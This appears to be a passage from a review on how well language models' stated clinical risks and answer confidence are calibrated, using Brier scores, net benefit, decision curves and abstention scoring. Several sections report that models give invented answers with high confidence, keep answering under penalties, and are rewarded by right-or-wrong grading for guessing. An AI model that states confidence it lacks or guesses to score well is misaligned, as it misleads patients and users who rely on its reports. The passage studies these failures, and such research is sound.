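GPT-5.5's average estimate was at least close to correct. Matsumoto, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage*, found a model that ranked patients better but gave probabilities much too low. They gave GPT-5 and the older GPT-4.1 admission data and brain scans from 175 patients in Kumamoto, Japan, who had bleeding within the brain tissue. The models estimated the probability that each patient would be dead or significantly disabled on leaving hospital, as 139 (79%) were.

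GPT-5 and a model trained on 352 earlier patients at the same hospital both had an AUC of 0.85. But GPT-5's Brier score was 17% worse than that from giving every patient the average risk, while the local model's was 23% better. At a threshold of 50%, GPT-5's net benefit was 0.50, compared with 0.59 for acting on everyone. Such a loss is expected when predictions are too low and the threshold is below the event rate. At 80%, just above the event rate, GPT-5's net benefit was 0.16, compared with −0.03 for acting on everyone, but GPT-4.1's was 0.35.

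Repeating the question wouldn't have solved the problem, because GPT-5 gave nearly the same low probabilities each time (repeatability was 0.95 over five runs). It did better when Matsumoto and colleagues put the local model's prediction and the weights of its predictors into the prompt. GPT-5's net benefit at a 50% threshold rose to 0.59, level with acting on everyone, and its AUC rose to 0.87. Its Brier score was then 19% better than the score from predicting the average risk for everyone, but still worse than the local model's own score. A hospital that has such a model and wants accurate probabilities could use that model's numbers directly.

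Models can also overestimate risk. *MedJev* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model, also called MedJev, that returns probabilities directly instead of writing text. It is therefore not an assistant in the usual sense, though its developers built it from a general-purpose one, Qwen3.5-9B. On records from a Boston hospital, MedJev predicted which patients would die during their stay with an AUC of 0.926. Its average predicted risk of death was 31%, but only 2.6% of the patients died.

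Lee and colleagues corrected this with logistic recalibration. Expected calibration error fell from 0.286 to about 0.03 with 50 patients whose outcomes were known, and to 0.007 in the main analysis. However, 50 patients would include only one or two deaths, and an error of 0.03 is larger than the death rate. A calibration slope for the recalibrated predictions would have been more informative.

GPT-5 underestimated risk where 79% of patients had the event, and MedJev greatly overestimated it where 2.6% did. This may be because models that don't know how common an event is in a particular hospital give risks too close to the middle of the scale. GPT-5.5 would then have had an easier task, because 30% of its patients had the event. This explanation is a guess based on three different systems, and MedJev's numbers were token probabilities, not stated risks. If it is right, assistants would tend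 to overestimate the risk of rare conditions, and calibration measured in one hospital would be weak evidence of calibration in another.

### Two open models and deaths after a heart attack

A decision curve can also show that a model has almost no influence on decisions. *Large Language Models and Artificial Neural Networks for Assessing 1-Year Mortality* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two small open models, Qwen-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, on the records of 2,758 patients who had left the Boston hospital alive after a heart attack. Of these patients, 475 (17.2%) died within a year. Each model read every patient's discharge record and chose a risk of death from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The paper compared them with SWEDEHEART-AI, a neural network that uses 21 facts about each patient and that other researchers had trained on more than 100,000 Swedish patients.

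SWEDEHEART-AI ranked the patients best, with a concordance index (a relative of the AUC) of 0.72, against 0.65 for Qwen-2 and 0.56 for Llama-3. At a threshold of 15%, its net benefit was 13.2 per 1,000 patients higher than that of treating everyone, compared with 0.4 for Qwen-2 and 0.1 for Llama-3. Either Qwen-2 and Llama-3 gave very few patients a risk of 0 or 0.1, or the patients given those estimates died at a rate close to 15%. A doctor with a 15% threshold would do about as well by treating everyone as by using either model.

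Llama-3 would have looked like the best of the three models if they had been judged by accuracy alone. At the cut-offs that Shi and colleagues chose for each model, it classified 81% of patients correctly. But it identified only 11% of those who died, and predicting survival for every patient would have been more accurate, at 83%.

Shi and colleagues show calibration plots only for SWEDEHEART-AI, which was poorly calibrated. The number of deaths was 0.478 times the number it predicted, which implies an average predicted risk of about 36%. Incomplete records may be part of the cause. An X-ray examination of the heart's arteries was recorded for 21% of the Boston patients, compared with 80% of the Swedish ones, and missing entries could have made well-treated patients appear to have received too little care. SWEDEHEART-AI's net benefit was positive only at thresholds below 19%, a little above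 the death rate, as expected for a model that overestimates risk. At a threshold of 15%, it was the most useful of the three even though its probabilities were about twice as high as they should have been.

### Comparison with trained models and simple scores

Three more studies compared language models with models trained on local patients. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now mainly of historical interest. *Prognostic Risk Prediction using Large Language Models* (Markus and Seinen) tested an open model, Qwen3-30B, on lists of diagnoses and drugs from Dutch general practices. *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction* (Liu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of which patients sent home from an emergency department would come back within nine days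 and need admission. The table compares the AUCs of the two kinds of model on the same patients.

| Study | Event | Language model | AUC | Comparison | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Transfer to intensive care | GPT-4 | 0.60 | Locally trained decision trees | 0.89 |
| Markus and Seinen | Dementia within five years | Qwen3-30B | 0.74 | Locally trained regression | 0.84 |
| Liu and colleagues, New York | Return and admission | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.75 | Locally trained decision trees | 0.72 |
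| Liu and colleagues, Nashville | Return and admission | GPT-5 mini | 0.79 | Locally trained regression | 0.80 |
| Matsumoto and colleagues | Death or disability | GPT-5 | 0.85 | Locally trained model | 0.85 |
| Lee and colleagues | Death in hospital | MedJev | 0.93 | Locally trained decision trees | 0.90 |
| Ay and colleagues | Delayed ischaemia | GPT-5.5 | 0.70–0.75 | SEBES, a score for brain swelling | 0.72 |

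GPT-4 and Qwen3-30B ranked patients clearly worse than trained models, but several newer language models matched or slightly outperformed them. *ClinicRealm*, a large benchmark, also disputes the common assumption that language models trail trained ones at prediction. But in *TRIAGE*, GPT-5.1 without extra training still scored 7 points below a specialised model on one set of patient records and 47 points below on another. These scores measure the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive than the AUC to false alarms when an event is rare.

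Part of the difference may come from what each hospital records. In New York, Gemini beat the trained model when given a few example patients with known outcomes. In Nashville, ordinary regression on coded data such as diagnoses and medications did as well as GPT-5 mini. Liu, Brown and colleagues suggest that the Nashville codes already contained most of the useful information, leaving less for a language model to find in the doctors' notes.

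Simple scores are also hard to outperform. SEBES rates brain swelling on a scan taken at admission, and GPT-5.5 never ranked patients significantly better, even with five days of data. Two other admission scores had AUCs of 0.683 and 0.671. GPT-5.5 was nominally better than the weaker one with data up to day 5, but Ay and colleagues made nine such comparisons without correcting for multiple testing. In Kumamoto, a five-item score called FUNC had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.85 for GPT-5, though its designers meant it to predict recovery after 90 days.

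Locally trained models have a clearer lead in calibration. In the study by Brown and colleagues, the trees had a Brier score of 0.042 for predicting transfer to intensive care, against 0.219 for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 scored 0.060 although it ranked patients worse than GPT-4, so GPT-4 was probably overestimating the risk of this rare event. Markus and Seinen also found that the trained model was much better calibrated. Qwen3-30B gave a narrow range of risk estimates and often repeated the same values.

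The advantage seems to come more from data on local outcomes than from the type of model. SWEDEHEART-AI was also a trained model, but it was badly calibrated when researchers moved it from Sweden to Boston. Language models can learn from outcomes too. In *TRIAGE*, the system trained on patients' outcomes had an average calibration error of 0.038 after a final stage of reinforcement learning, compared with 0.239 for gpt-oss-120b, an open model without that training.

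### How many studies check more than ranking?

Liu, Brown and colleagues write that most evaluations look at one dimension of performance, usually discrimination, though nobody seems to have published an exact count. Their own study covers discrimination, data needs, running costs and invented facts, but not calibration or net benefit. The review *Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine* summarises earlier studies of ChatGPT in the same way. For example, it gives an AUC of 0.85 for GPT-4's predictions of death after cardiac arrest, but no information about calibration.

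Of the six studies in the table, only two include decision curves, and only Ay and colleagues report a calibration slope for an assistant. Some study designs rule out a slope. In *Trajectory-aware risk stratification of oral lichen planus*, ChatGPT labelled patients' risk of mouth cancer low, moderate or high, so the researchers could report an AUC of 0.942 but couldn't assess calibration. *Performance, Recalibration, and Implementation of In-Hospital Mortality Prediction Models for Myocardial Infarction* finds that studies of machine-learning models for heart attack patients also report calibration and decision curves inconsistently.

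When a study doesn't report the calibration slope, readers can miss a serious problem. *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models* reports a slope of 4.71 for models that researchers had trained to detect suicidal thoughts. With that slope, when the stated odds double, the real odds rise 26-fold, so the models' probabilities greatly understate differences in risk.

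## Can the same tests judge an assistant's confidence in its own answers?

An assistant that says "I'm 90% sure of my answer" is making a prediction, which researchers can test the same way they test a stated risk. The event is that the answer is correct, and the action is relying on it. Researchers usually check answers against an answer key, so they can test thousands of questions without following patients for 30 days.

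"Overconfident" can mean either that confidence is too high on average (negative calibration-in-the-large) or that it varies too much from answer to answer (a slope below 1).

### The correction changes with the questions

Machine-learning papers rarely report a calibration slope, but some report a temperature, and the slope is one divided by the temperature when no intercept is fitted. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) had eleven small open models answer multiple-choice questions with a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, which contains questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. Shen fitted each model's temperatures on 200 questions from each set and tested them on the rest.

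For Qwen2.5-7B, the temperature was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, which correspond to slopes of about 1.03 and 0.11. Someone who tested the model only on ARC's school science questions would have seen little reason to adjust its confidence, but the correction from TruthfulQA would turn a stated 90% into 56%.

These slopes probably overstate how much of the miscalibration came from the spread of the model's confidence. Shen chose the temperature that minimised expected calibration error, and without an intercept the temperature also had to correct the average confidence. Qwen2.5-7B answered 88% of the ARC questions correctly but only 69% of the TruthfulQA questions, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones equally badly on both (AUC 0.58). A joint fit of slope and intercept might therefore have found a low slope on both sets and a much lower intercept on TruthfulQA.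 Either way, a correction that suits one set of questions is wrong for the other, so a calibration result applies to a model on a particular task.

The main reason is that the models' confidence hardly varied with difficulty. Median confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both sets, while accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. Larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy rose towards their confidence, which stayed roughly the same.

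Temperature scaling failed for eight of the 22 combinations of model and question set. In these cases the model was nearly always more than 50% confident but was right less than half the time, and changing the temperature cannot move a prediction across 50%. Gemma3-1B, for example, answered 25.5% of the ARC questions correctly. Its calibration error was 0.69 before correction, 0.26 with the best temperature and 0.03 once Shen added an intercept.

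Shen also tested whether models or tasks could share a correction, using the 14 combinations for which temperature scaling could work. The average calibration error was 0.157 with one temperature for everything, 0.155 with one for each question set, and 0.072 with one for each combination. Confidence thresholds didn't transfer between question sets either. Shen chose thresholds that kept the error rate among accepted answers to 20% on ARC, then applied them to TruthfulQA. The error rate there exceeded 20% for all five models in this test, and about half of the answers accepted from Llama3.1-8B were wrong.

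The order of the answer options could have hidden much of this overconfidence. In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen started from, the correct option came first in all 817 questions, so a model that always chose "A" would have been right every time. Shen shuffled the options before testing.

### Confidence on medical questions

In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) gave ten open models 1,810 questions from eleven clinical specialties. They found that both calibration and discrimination varied even within medicine, by specialty and by type of question, such as diagnosis or treatment. Llama-3.1-70B answered 93% correctly in clinical psychology but only 34% in speech and language pathology, where guessing among the four options would have scored 25%. If it had reported 90% confidence in every answer, it would have been about right in clinical psychology and far too confident in speech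 and language pathology.

Older assistants' confidence was little help in spotting errors in medical answers. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, tested twelve models on 655 specialist exam questions, each in three wordings. Each model's average confidence was at most about 6 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Less accurate models tended to be more confident. Qwen2-7B averaged 76% confidence with 46% accuracy, while GPT-4o averaged 63% confidence with 74% accuracy.

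Newer models show a clearer difference, but not enough to make their stated confidence trustworthy. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used 94 quiz cases from a Korean radiology society. The table shows the results for each model's first answer. The last column is the Brier score the model would have had if it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence every time.

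| Model | Accuracy | AUC of confidence | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Brier score from stating overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67% | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.230 | 0.221 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74% | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.229 | 0.190 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 49% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.339 | 0.250 |

Lower Brier scores are better, so all three models would have scored better by reporting the same confidence for every answer. GPT-5's and Claude's confidence still ranked their answers usefully, and recalibration could keep that ranking while removing the overconfidence. Gemini was the most accurate of the three, but its confidence was barely better than chance at picking out its errors. With only 94 cases, the intervals around these AUCs are about 0.2 wide.

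Han and colleagues got better results by running each case 20 times and multiplying the share of runs that chose an answer by the average confidence in it. For GPT-5, this cut the calibration error to 0.10 and the Brier score to 0.185. Part of the improvement in calibration may be arithmetic, because the confidence was too high and multiplying it by a share cannot raise it.

### Do medical models abstain when they should?

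A model that recognises its own uncertainty should be more likely to abstain when a question lacks the facts needed to answer it. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested this with medical exam questions. They used a language model to remove essential details from the questions, and also made versions with an added option to abstain. They measured uncertainty from token probabilities, not from stated confidence.

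Adding the option to abstain raised the models' uncertainty much more than removing the essential facts did. Patients need the opposite, because they may forget to mention an important fact, such as chest pain that spreads to the arm, and are unlikely to offer the assistant a list of answers that includes "I don't know". Machcha and colleagues found that even highly accurate models often failed to abstain, and that larger models and more elaborate prompts brought little improvement.

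In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested models on 500 medical questions. The models differed widely in how well they abstained when the correct answer was unavailable, and some persistently gave invented answers with high confidence.

### Results from frontier models

Frontier models can state well-calibrated confidence on some tests. In the benchmark of 200 four-option questions described earlier, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro shared the best Brier score of any model, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random with 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Newer models were not always better calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score (0.367), behind models from the previous generation.

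The best models and the volunteer scored equally, but the volunteer's confidence added more information. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so stating 82.7% confidence every time would have scored 0.143. Its actual confidence improved on that by 28%. The volunteer answered 70.5% correctly, and the same calculation gives an improvement of about 50%. However, one person is a very small sample.

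These questions also make it unusually easy to judge one's own chances of answering correctly. A quarter of them are "unknowable", such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, and another quarter are calculations. The volunteer answered 28% of the unknowable questions and 88% of the calculations correctly. The volunteer could have achieved about half of the improvement just by recognising which of the four types a question belonged to and stating the usual accuracy for that type. This would not work with a set of similar medical questions.

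Results are worse on harder material. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering by AI agents, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers at 90–100% confidence. In one condition, 123 answers in that range had an average confidence of 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. That confidence implies about 2 errors, but there were 21. Claude Fable 5 spread its answers more widely over the confidence scale.

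The largest gap between stated confidence and success comes from research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Of these, 87 were still open and clearly stated. The model put its chance of settling each of the 87 at 61.7% on average, and it settled 9 (10.3%).

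Its probabilities were still informative. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures that it had given at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70. A rough fit to the published results gives a calibration slope of about 1.5 (95% interval 0.2 to 2.7) and a calibration-in-the-large of −2.8, which means the actual odds of success were about one-sixteenth of the stated odds. Someone who saw only the slope might conclude that the model was slightly too cautious.

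Part of the overestimate may come from how Khaitan and colleagues set up the test. They had the model choose problems for which its estimate was high, which favours problems whose chances it had overestimated. The model might have done better on conjectures someone else picked.

### How many answers could a user accept?

Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a user can rely on many answers. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, looked for a confidence threshold above which an assistant's answers need no human review. They required 95% certainty that no more than a chosen share of the accepted answers would be wrong. They tested nine ways of measuring confidence in five open models that answer questions about medical images.

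On a set of questions about scans and X-rays, with answers from all five models pooled, the method with the lowest calibration error (3.1%) let a user accept 7.6% of the answers at a 20% error limit. Two simple measures based on token probabilities, which aren't meant to be probabilities of being right, allowed 11.5%. The models' own ratings of their answers, from 0 to 100, had a calibration error of 30%, and no threshold met the limit. No method met a 10% limit. For each of the three most accurate models separately, the best method let a user accept roughly half of the answers at the 20% limit.

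Shen found much the same with text questions. A threshold met the 20% limit for only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set, and none met a 10% limit. Even Qwen2.5-14B, which answered 92% of the ARC questions correctly, had no threshold that met the 10% limit. With so many thresholds to try, 200 questions were too few to rule out an error rate above 10%.

A fixed error limit of 20% allows an error rate of 20% but not 21%, and it ignores the right answers that a user accepts. Net benefit weighs those right answers against the wrong ones.

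### Abstention scores are net benefit

Net benefit needs no new formula here, because each part of the calculation has a direct counterpart.

| | Stated risk | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The person has a heart problem | The answer is correct |
| Action | Go to hospital | Rely on the answer |
| True positive | A necessary trip | Relying on a right answer |
| False positive | A needless trip | Relying on a wrong answer |
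| Act on everyone | Everyone goes | Rely on every answer |
| Act on no one | Nobody goes | Ignore the assistant |

The threshold here is usually high, because acting on wrong medical advice is usually much worse than ignoring correct advice. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer counts nine times as much as a correct one.

All 123 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol had a stated confidence of at least 90%, so a person with a threshold of 90% would rely on every one. The net benefit is 0.829 − 0.171 × 9 = −0.71, which is far worse than ignoring the model. For a person with a threshold of 80%, it is 0.829 − 0.171 × 4 = 0.15, so relying on the answers is better than ignoring them. The model's stated confidence makes no difference to either result, because it never fell below either threshold.

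The same calculation appears in machine learning as a way of marking exams. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose adding an instruction to test questions that tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer then scores 1, a wrong one scores −*t*/(1 − *t*), and "I don't know" scores 0. Averaging these marks over *n* questions gives

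right answers/*n* − wrong answers/*n* × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is net benefit at threshold *t*. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 50% and 9 at 90%. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

Ordinary accuracy is the net benefit at a threshold of 0%, where a wrong answer carries no penalty and the best policy is to answer every question. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". They argue that this marking rewards models for guessing, which helps explain why models make things up. In decision-curve terms, developers have been optimising for a threshold of 0%, although someone with a medical question needs a high one.

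Researchers can also calculate net benefit from studies that weren't designed to measure it. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, counts correct, wrong and withheld recommendations per 100 patients at a given confidence threshold. To get the net benefit for any user who follows the recommendations given at that threshold, researchers can subtract the weighted number of wrong recommendations from the number of correct ones and divide by 100.

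Net benefit treats every right answer as equally valuable and every wrong one as equally harmful. That assumption is harder to defend for exam questions than it was for chest pain. "Go to hospital" is one action with roughly similar stakes for everyone, but an exam may include questions about both a lethal drug dose and the name of a bone. A single threshold can't suit both, so a decision curve for a mixed exam doesn't describe any particular user. Researchers could avoid this by testing a single kind of question, such as whether two drugs are safe together.

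### The area under the decision curve

*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) combines all the thresholds into one number, the Behavioral Alignment Score. It starts from the same marks for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and averages the result over every threshold from 0 to 1. The paper doesn't cite decision curve analysis, but this average is the area under the decision curve.

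The score has a simple form because each answer can be considered separately. An answer with confidence *s* counts at every threshold up to *s*, and above that the user ignores it. A right answer adds 1 at each of those thresholds, so its area is *s*. A wrong answer subtracts *t*/(1 − *t*), which is the same as 1/(1 − *t*) − 1. Adding this up from 0 to *s* gives a loss of −ln(1 − *s*) − *s*. The score for one answer is therefore

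*s* if the answer is right

*s* + ln(1 − *s*) if the answer is wrong

and the BAS is the average over all answers. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score is *s* + (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *s*). This is highest when *s* equals *p*, so a model can't expect to gain by overstating or understating its confidence.

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average if 90% of answers are right |
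|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.19 | 0.43 |
| 90% | 0.90 | −1.40 | 0.67 |
| 99% | 0.99 | −3.62 | 0.53 |
| 99.99% | 1.00 | −8.21 | 0.08 |

Raising the stated confidence from 90% to 99% gains 0.09 if the answer is right and loses 2.21 if it is wrong. Stating 99% is therefore better than stating 90% only if the answer has at least a 96% chance of being right.

A wrong answer given with 100% confidence would score minus infinity, so Wu and colleagues replace 100% with 99.99%. This choice affects the result, as it does with the calibration slope. Using 99.9% instead would reduce the penalty for a "certain" error from 8.21 to 5.91.

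### Which thresholds should count?

The BAS gives every threshold equal weight, while Vickers and his co-authors advise researchers to choose a reasonable range before looking at a decision curve. This matters most for the largest penalties. When an answer with 99.99% confidence is wrong, more than half of the 8.21 penalty comes from thresholds above 99%. If researchers counted only thresholds between 50% and 90%, the penalty would be 1.21 whether the stated confidence was 90% or 99.99%, since everyone with a threshold in that range would have relied on the answer either way.

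Some decisions call for a very high confidence threshold. If an assistant tells a person with chest pain that it isn't their heart, relying on the answer means staying at home. Emergency medicine's limit of a 1% risk then becomes a confidence threshold of 99%. Thresholds between 50% and 90% are irrelevant to this person, though they may be the only ones that matter to someone settling a bet about a tennis player. A score that averages over both people is useful for comparing models in general, but neither person can use it to decide whether to rely on an answer.

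Wu and colleagues allow for this with a weighting function, which can put more weight on high thresholds. On a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o's score fell from −5.06 with equal weights to −13.61 with weights that rise with the square of the threshold. However, Wu and colleagues recommend equal weights as the default, and their alternatives still cover the whole scale. Setting the weight to zero outside a chosen range would follow the clinical advice more closely. An assistant could still do no better than to report its honest confidence, but any two confidence levels on the same side of the range would get the same score.

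Weighting all thresholds equally is also a choice that affects the result, and Millard and colleagues warned that adding up net benefit over thresholds needs a justification. If researchers instead use the Brier curve's weights, they multiply net benefit by 1 − *t* before taking the area. A wrong answer then subtracts *s*²/2, which is never more than 0.5, and the total area equals half the difference between the accuracy and the Brier score. The same "certain" error therefore subtracts 8.21 with equal weights and 0.5 with the Brier curve's weights. Researchers can avoid choosing between these weights by showing a decision curve over a stated range of thresholds.

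### Equal calibration error, very different scores

Wu and colleagues tested twelve models from 2024 and 2025 on three kinds of questions: MedQA (medical exam questions), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and AIME (competition mathematics). The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the score each model would have had if it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

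| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | BAS | BAS from stating overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MedQA | 92.1% | 2.6% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | MedQA | 91.3% | 3.5% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Phi-4 | MedQA | 80.8% | 14.2% | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 | SimpleQA | 19.4% | 68.1% | −2.97 | 0.02 |
| Mistral Medium | SimpleQA | 20.2% | 68.8% | −1.26 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o | AIME | 11.7% | 73.8% | −5.06 | 0.01 |

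All twelve models had positive scores on MedQA and negative scores on SimpleQA. On SimpleQA's factual questions, a person would have done better, on average over all thresholds, to ignore the models than to follow their stated confidence. The good scores on MedQA come mostly from the models' accuracy. GPT-4o's stated confidence was no more useful there than a fixed 91.3% for every answer, and DeepSeek-R1's was only slightly more useful than its average.

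Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same accuracy and calibration error on SimpleQA, and they ranked their answers about equally well. Llama's score was far lower because it gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 100%, where the penalty grows fastest. Expected calibration error is almost the same whether those answers have 95% or 99.99% confidence. The difference would matter to a person with a threshold of 99%, who would rely on Llama's errors and ignore many of Mistral's. The size of the gap between the two scores still depends on the weighting and on the value substituted for 100% confidence.

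Wu and colleagues got much better scores by changing how they asked models for confidence. They asked five models to list three candidate answers with a probability for each, and used the most probable one. This raised Llama's score on SimpleQA from −2.97 to −0.25 and left accuracy largely unchanged. Dividing probability among several answers may make it harder for a model to give one of them nearly 100%. Asking Llama to reconsider its confidence in a second step raised its score only to −2.05. All five models' scores stayed below zero with every method.

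Wu and colleagues recalibrated Llama's confidence by fitting an isotonic regression on 1,000 questions and applying it to another 1,000. The calibration error fell from 68.1% to 1.5%, and the BAS rose from −2.97 to 0.02.

Llama is now well calibrated by the usual measure. But stating 19.4% for every answer would also score 0.02, so the recalibrated confidence contains almost no information about which answers are right. With the same accuracy, Llama would score 0.194 if its confidence perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones. Recalibration has protected people from relying on wrong answers mainly by leading them to rely on almost no answers. This is a real improvement over −2.97, but a person who needs an answer is hardly better off than without the assistant.

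### Models that keep answering

In all these calculations, a person compares the stated confidence with their own threshold. An assistant could instead make the comparison itself and abstain when it isn't confident enough. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this, using a method they call RiskEval.

They told ten models that a right answer scored 1, abstaining scored 0 and a wrong answer lost a stated number of points, from 0.1 to 100. With a penalty of λ, answering is worthwhile only if the model's confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), so the thresholds ran from 9% to 99%. The models had to work out the threshold. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and from two easier sets.

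The models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose. Their stated confidence didn't change, nor should it have, since a penalty doesn't affect how likely an answer is to be right. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference. The open models that Liu, Ding and colleagues asked about diabetes risk had similar trouble with stated costs.

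Wang and colleagues then decided for the models when to abstain. They counted an answer as an abstention if its stated confidence was below the correct threshold. The table shows results on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 and above. The score is net benefit multiplied by 1 − *t*, which keeps the largest penalties from dominating the average.

| Model | Model decides | Threshold applied from outside |
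|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next, with reasoning | −0.79 | −0.37 |

The outside threshold reduced the losses of all ten models, so their stated confidence contained information that they didn't use when deciding whether to answer. But all ten still scored below zero, worse than a program that replied "I don't know" to every question. GPT-5 nano came closest to zero because its stated confidence averaged only about 50%, so the threshold withheld almost all of its answers. Qwen3-Next's stated confidence averaged 94%, and many of its wrong answers passed even a strict threshold.

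The models were right more often on graduate-level science questions, and nine of the ten had a positive score averaged over all penalties when the threshold was applied from outside. The threshold raised scores less on these questions. For example, Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 0.37 to 0.39.

Like the diabetes study, these results favour asking an assistant for a number and comparing it with one's own threshold. They are weaker evidence about the newest models, which Wang and colleagues didn't test. They also don't help a person who receives a confident paragraph and never asks for a number.

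### What is "I don't know" worth to a sick person?

Every score in this comparison gives 0 for abstaining. That is reasonable in an exam, where a blank answer has no consequences, but a person with chest pain still has to do something after the assistant declines to answer.

Suppose an assistant can either tell people "it's not your heart" or abstain, and people rely on that answer only if it is at least 99% likely to be right. Going to hospital scores 0. Staying at home scores 1 if the heart is fine, because it avoids a needless trip, and −99 if there is a heart problem. Now suppose the assistant abstains for 100 people, of whom 5 have a heart problem. If they all go to hospital, the average score is 0. If they all stay at home, it is 0.95 − 0.05 × 99 = −4.0, the same as if the assistant had told them all it wasn't their heart.

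The value of abstaining also changes when the assistant should answer. If abstaining is worth *v* instead of 0, the assistant should answer when its probability of being right is at least

*t* + *v* × (1 − *t*)

If the threshold is 90% and abstaining is worth *v* = −1, the assistant should answer once it is 80% confident, because abstaining would leave the person worse off than the scoring assumes. This could apply to someone who can't reach a doctor and will otherwise follow a neighbour's advice. If abstaining leads the person to a good doctor and *v* = 0.5, the assistant should answer only once it is 95% confident. A model that abstains often may therefore be safe for people with easy access to care but harmful for people without it.

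Some ways of abstaining are better than others. If the assistant says "I can't tell, so please go to hospital now", it may protect a person who would stay at home if it said only "I don't know". The assistant could also ask how long the pain has lasted and whether it spreads to the arm, and then give an answer it couldn't have given before. Machcha and colleagues point out that patients seldom give all the relevant information in a single exchange, but their multiple-choice format doesn't allow follow-up questions.

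Kalai and colleagues accept that right, wrong and "I don't know" form a "false trichotomy", because a model can also express uncertainty by hedging, leaving out details or asking a question. They write that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely real-world harm, but that this depends on the problem, the application and the users, so they settle for a threshold stated in the prompt. That is a sensible compromise for a benchmark that many developers share, but a hospital or health service that wants to know whether its own patients are better off would have to find out what those patients do after the assistant declines to answer.

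## What happens to the tests when the same question gets different answers?

Both tests assume that a prediction is a function of the patient's data. If *x* stands for the HEART score's five inputs, the risk is *f*(*x*). An assistant's stated risk is better written as

stated risk = *f*(*x*, *w*, *r*)

Here *w* is the wording of the question, including any irrelevant details the person mentions, and *r* is the randomness in a particular run. Researchers can still calculate the calibration slope and net benefit, but what these mean depends on how the researchers handled *w* and *r*.

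### Temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero reduces run-to-run variation but may not eliminate it. The model then always picks the token with the highest probability (greedy decoding), but the probabilities themselves can change slightly from run to run.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited digits, so the order of addition can affect the last digit. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. A company's server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch and still give one request slightly different scores in another batch. The software developer Simon Willison quotes an article in which the AI company Thinking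 Machines Lab says that nearly all such services give varying answers mainly because their load, and therefore their batch size, varies.

A difference in the last digit usually has no effect, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that it can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied. If "10" and "15" are almost equally probable as the next token in "your risk is about", other people's traffic could determine which one a patient reads. The assistant then bases the rest of its answer on that number.

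Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, measured this with two small open models. When their server handled one request at a time, 20 identical calls at temperature zero always produced the same text. When they added other traffic, identical calls produced more than one text in 4 of 12 test conditions. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed one component of the software that runs the model and got different text for 39% to 55% of prompts.

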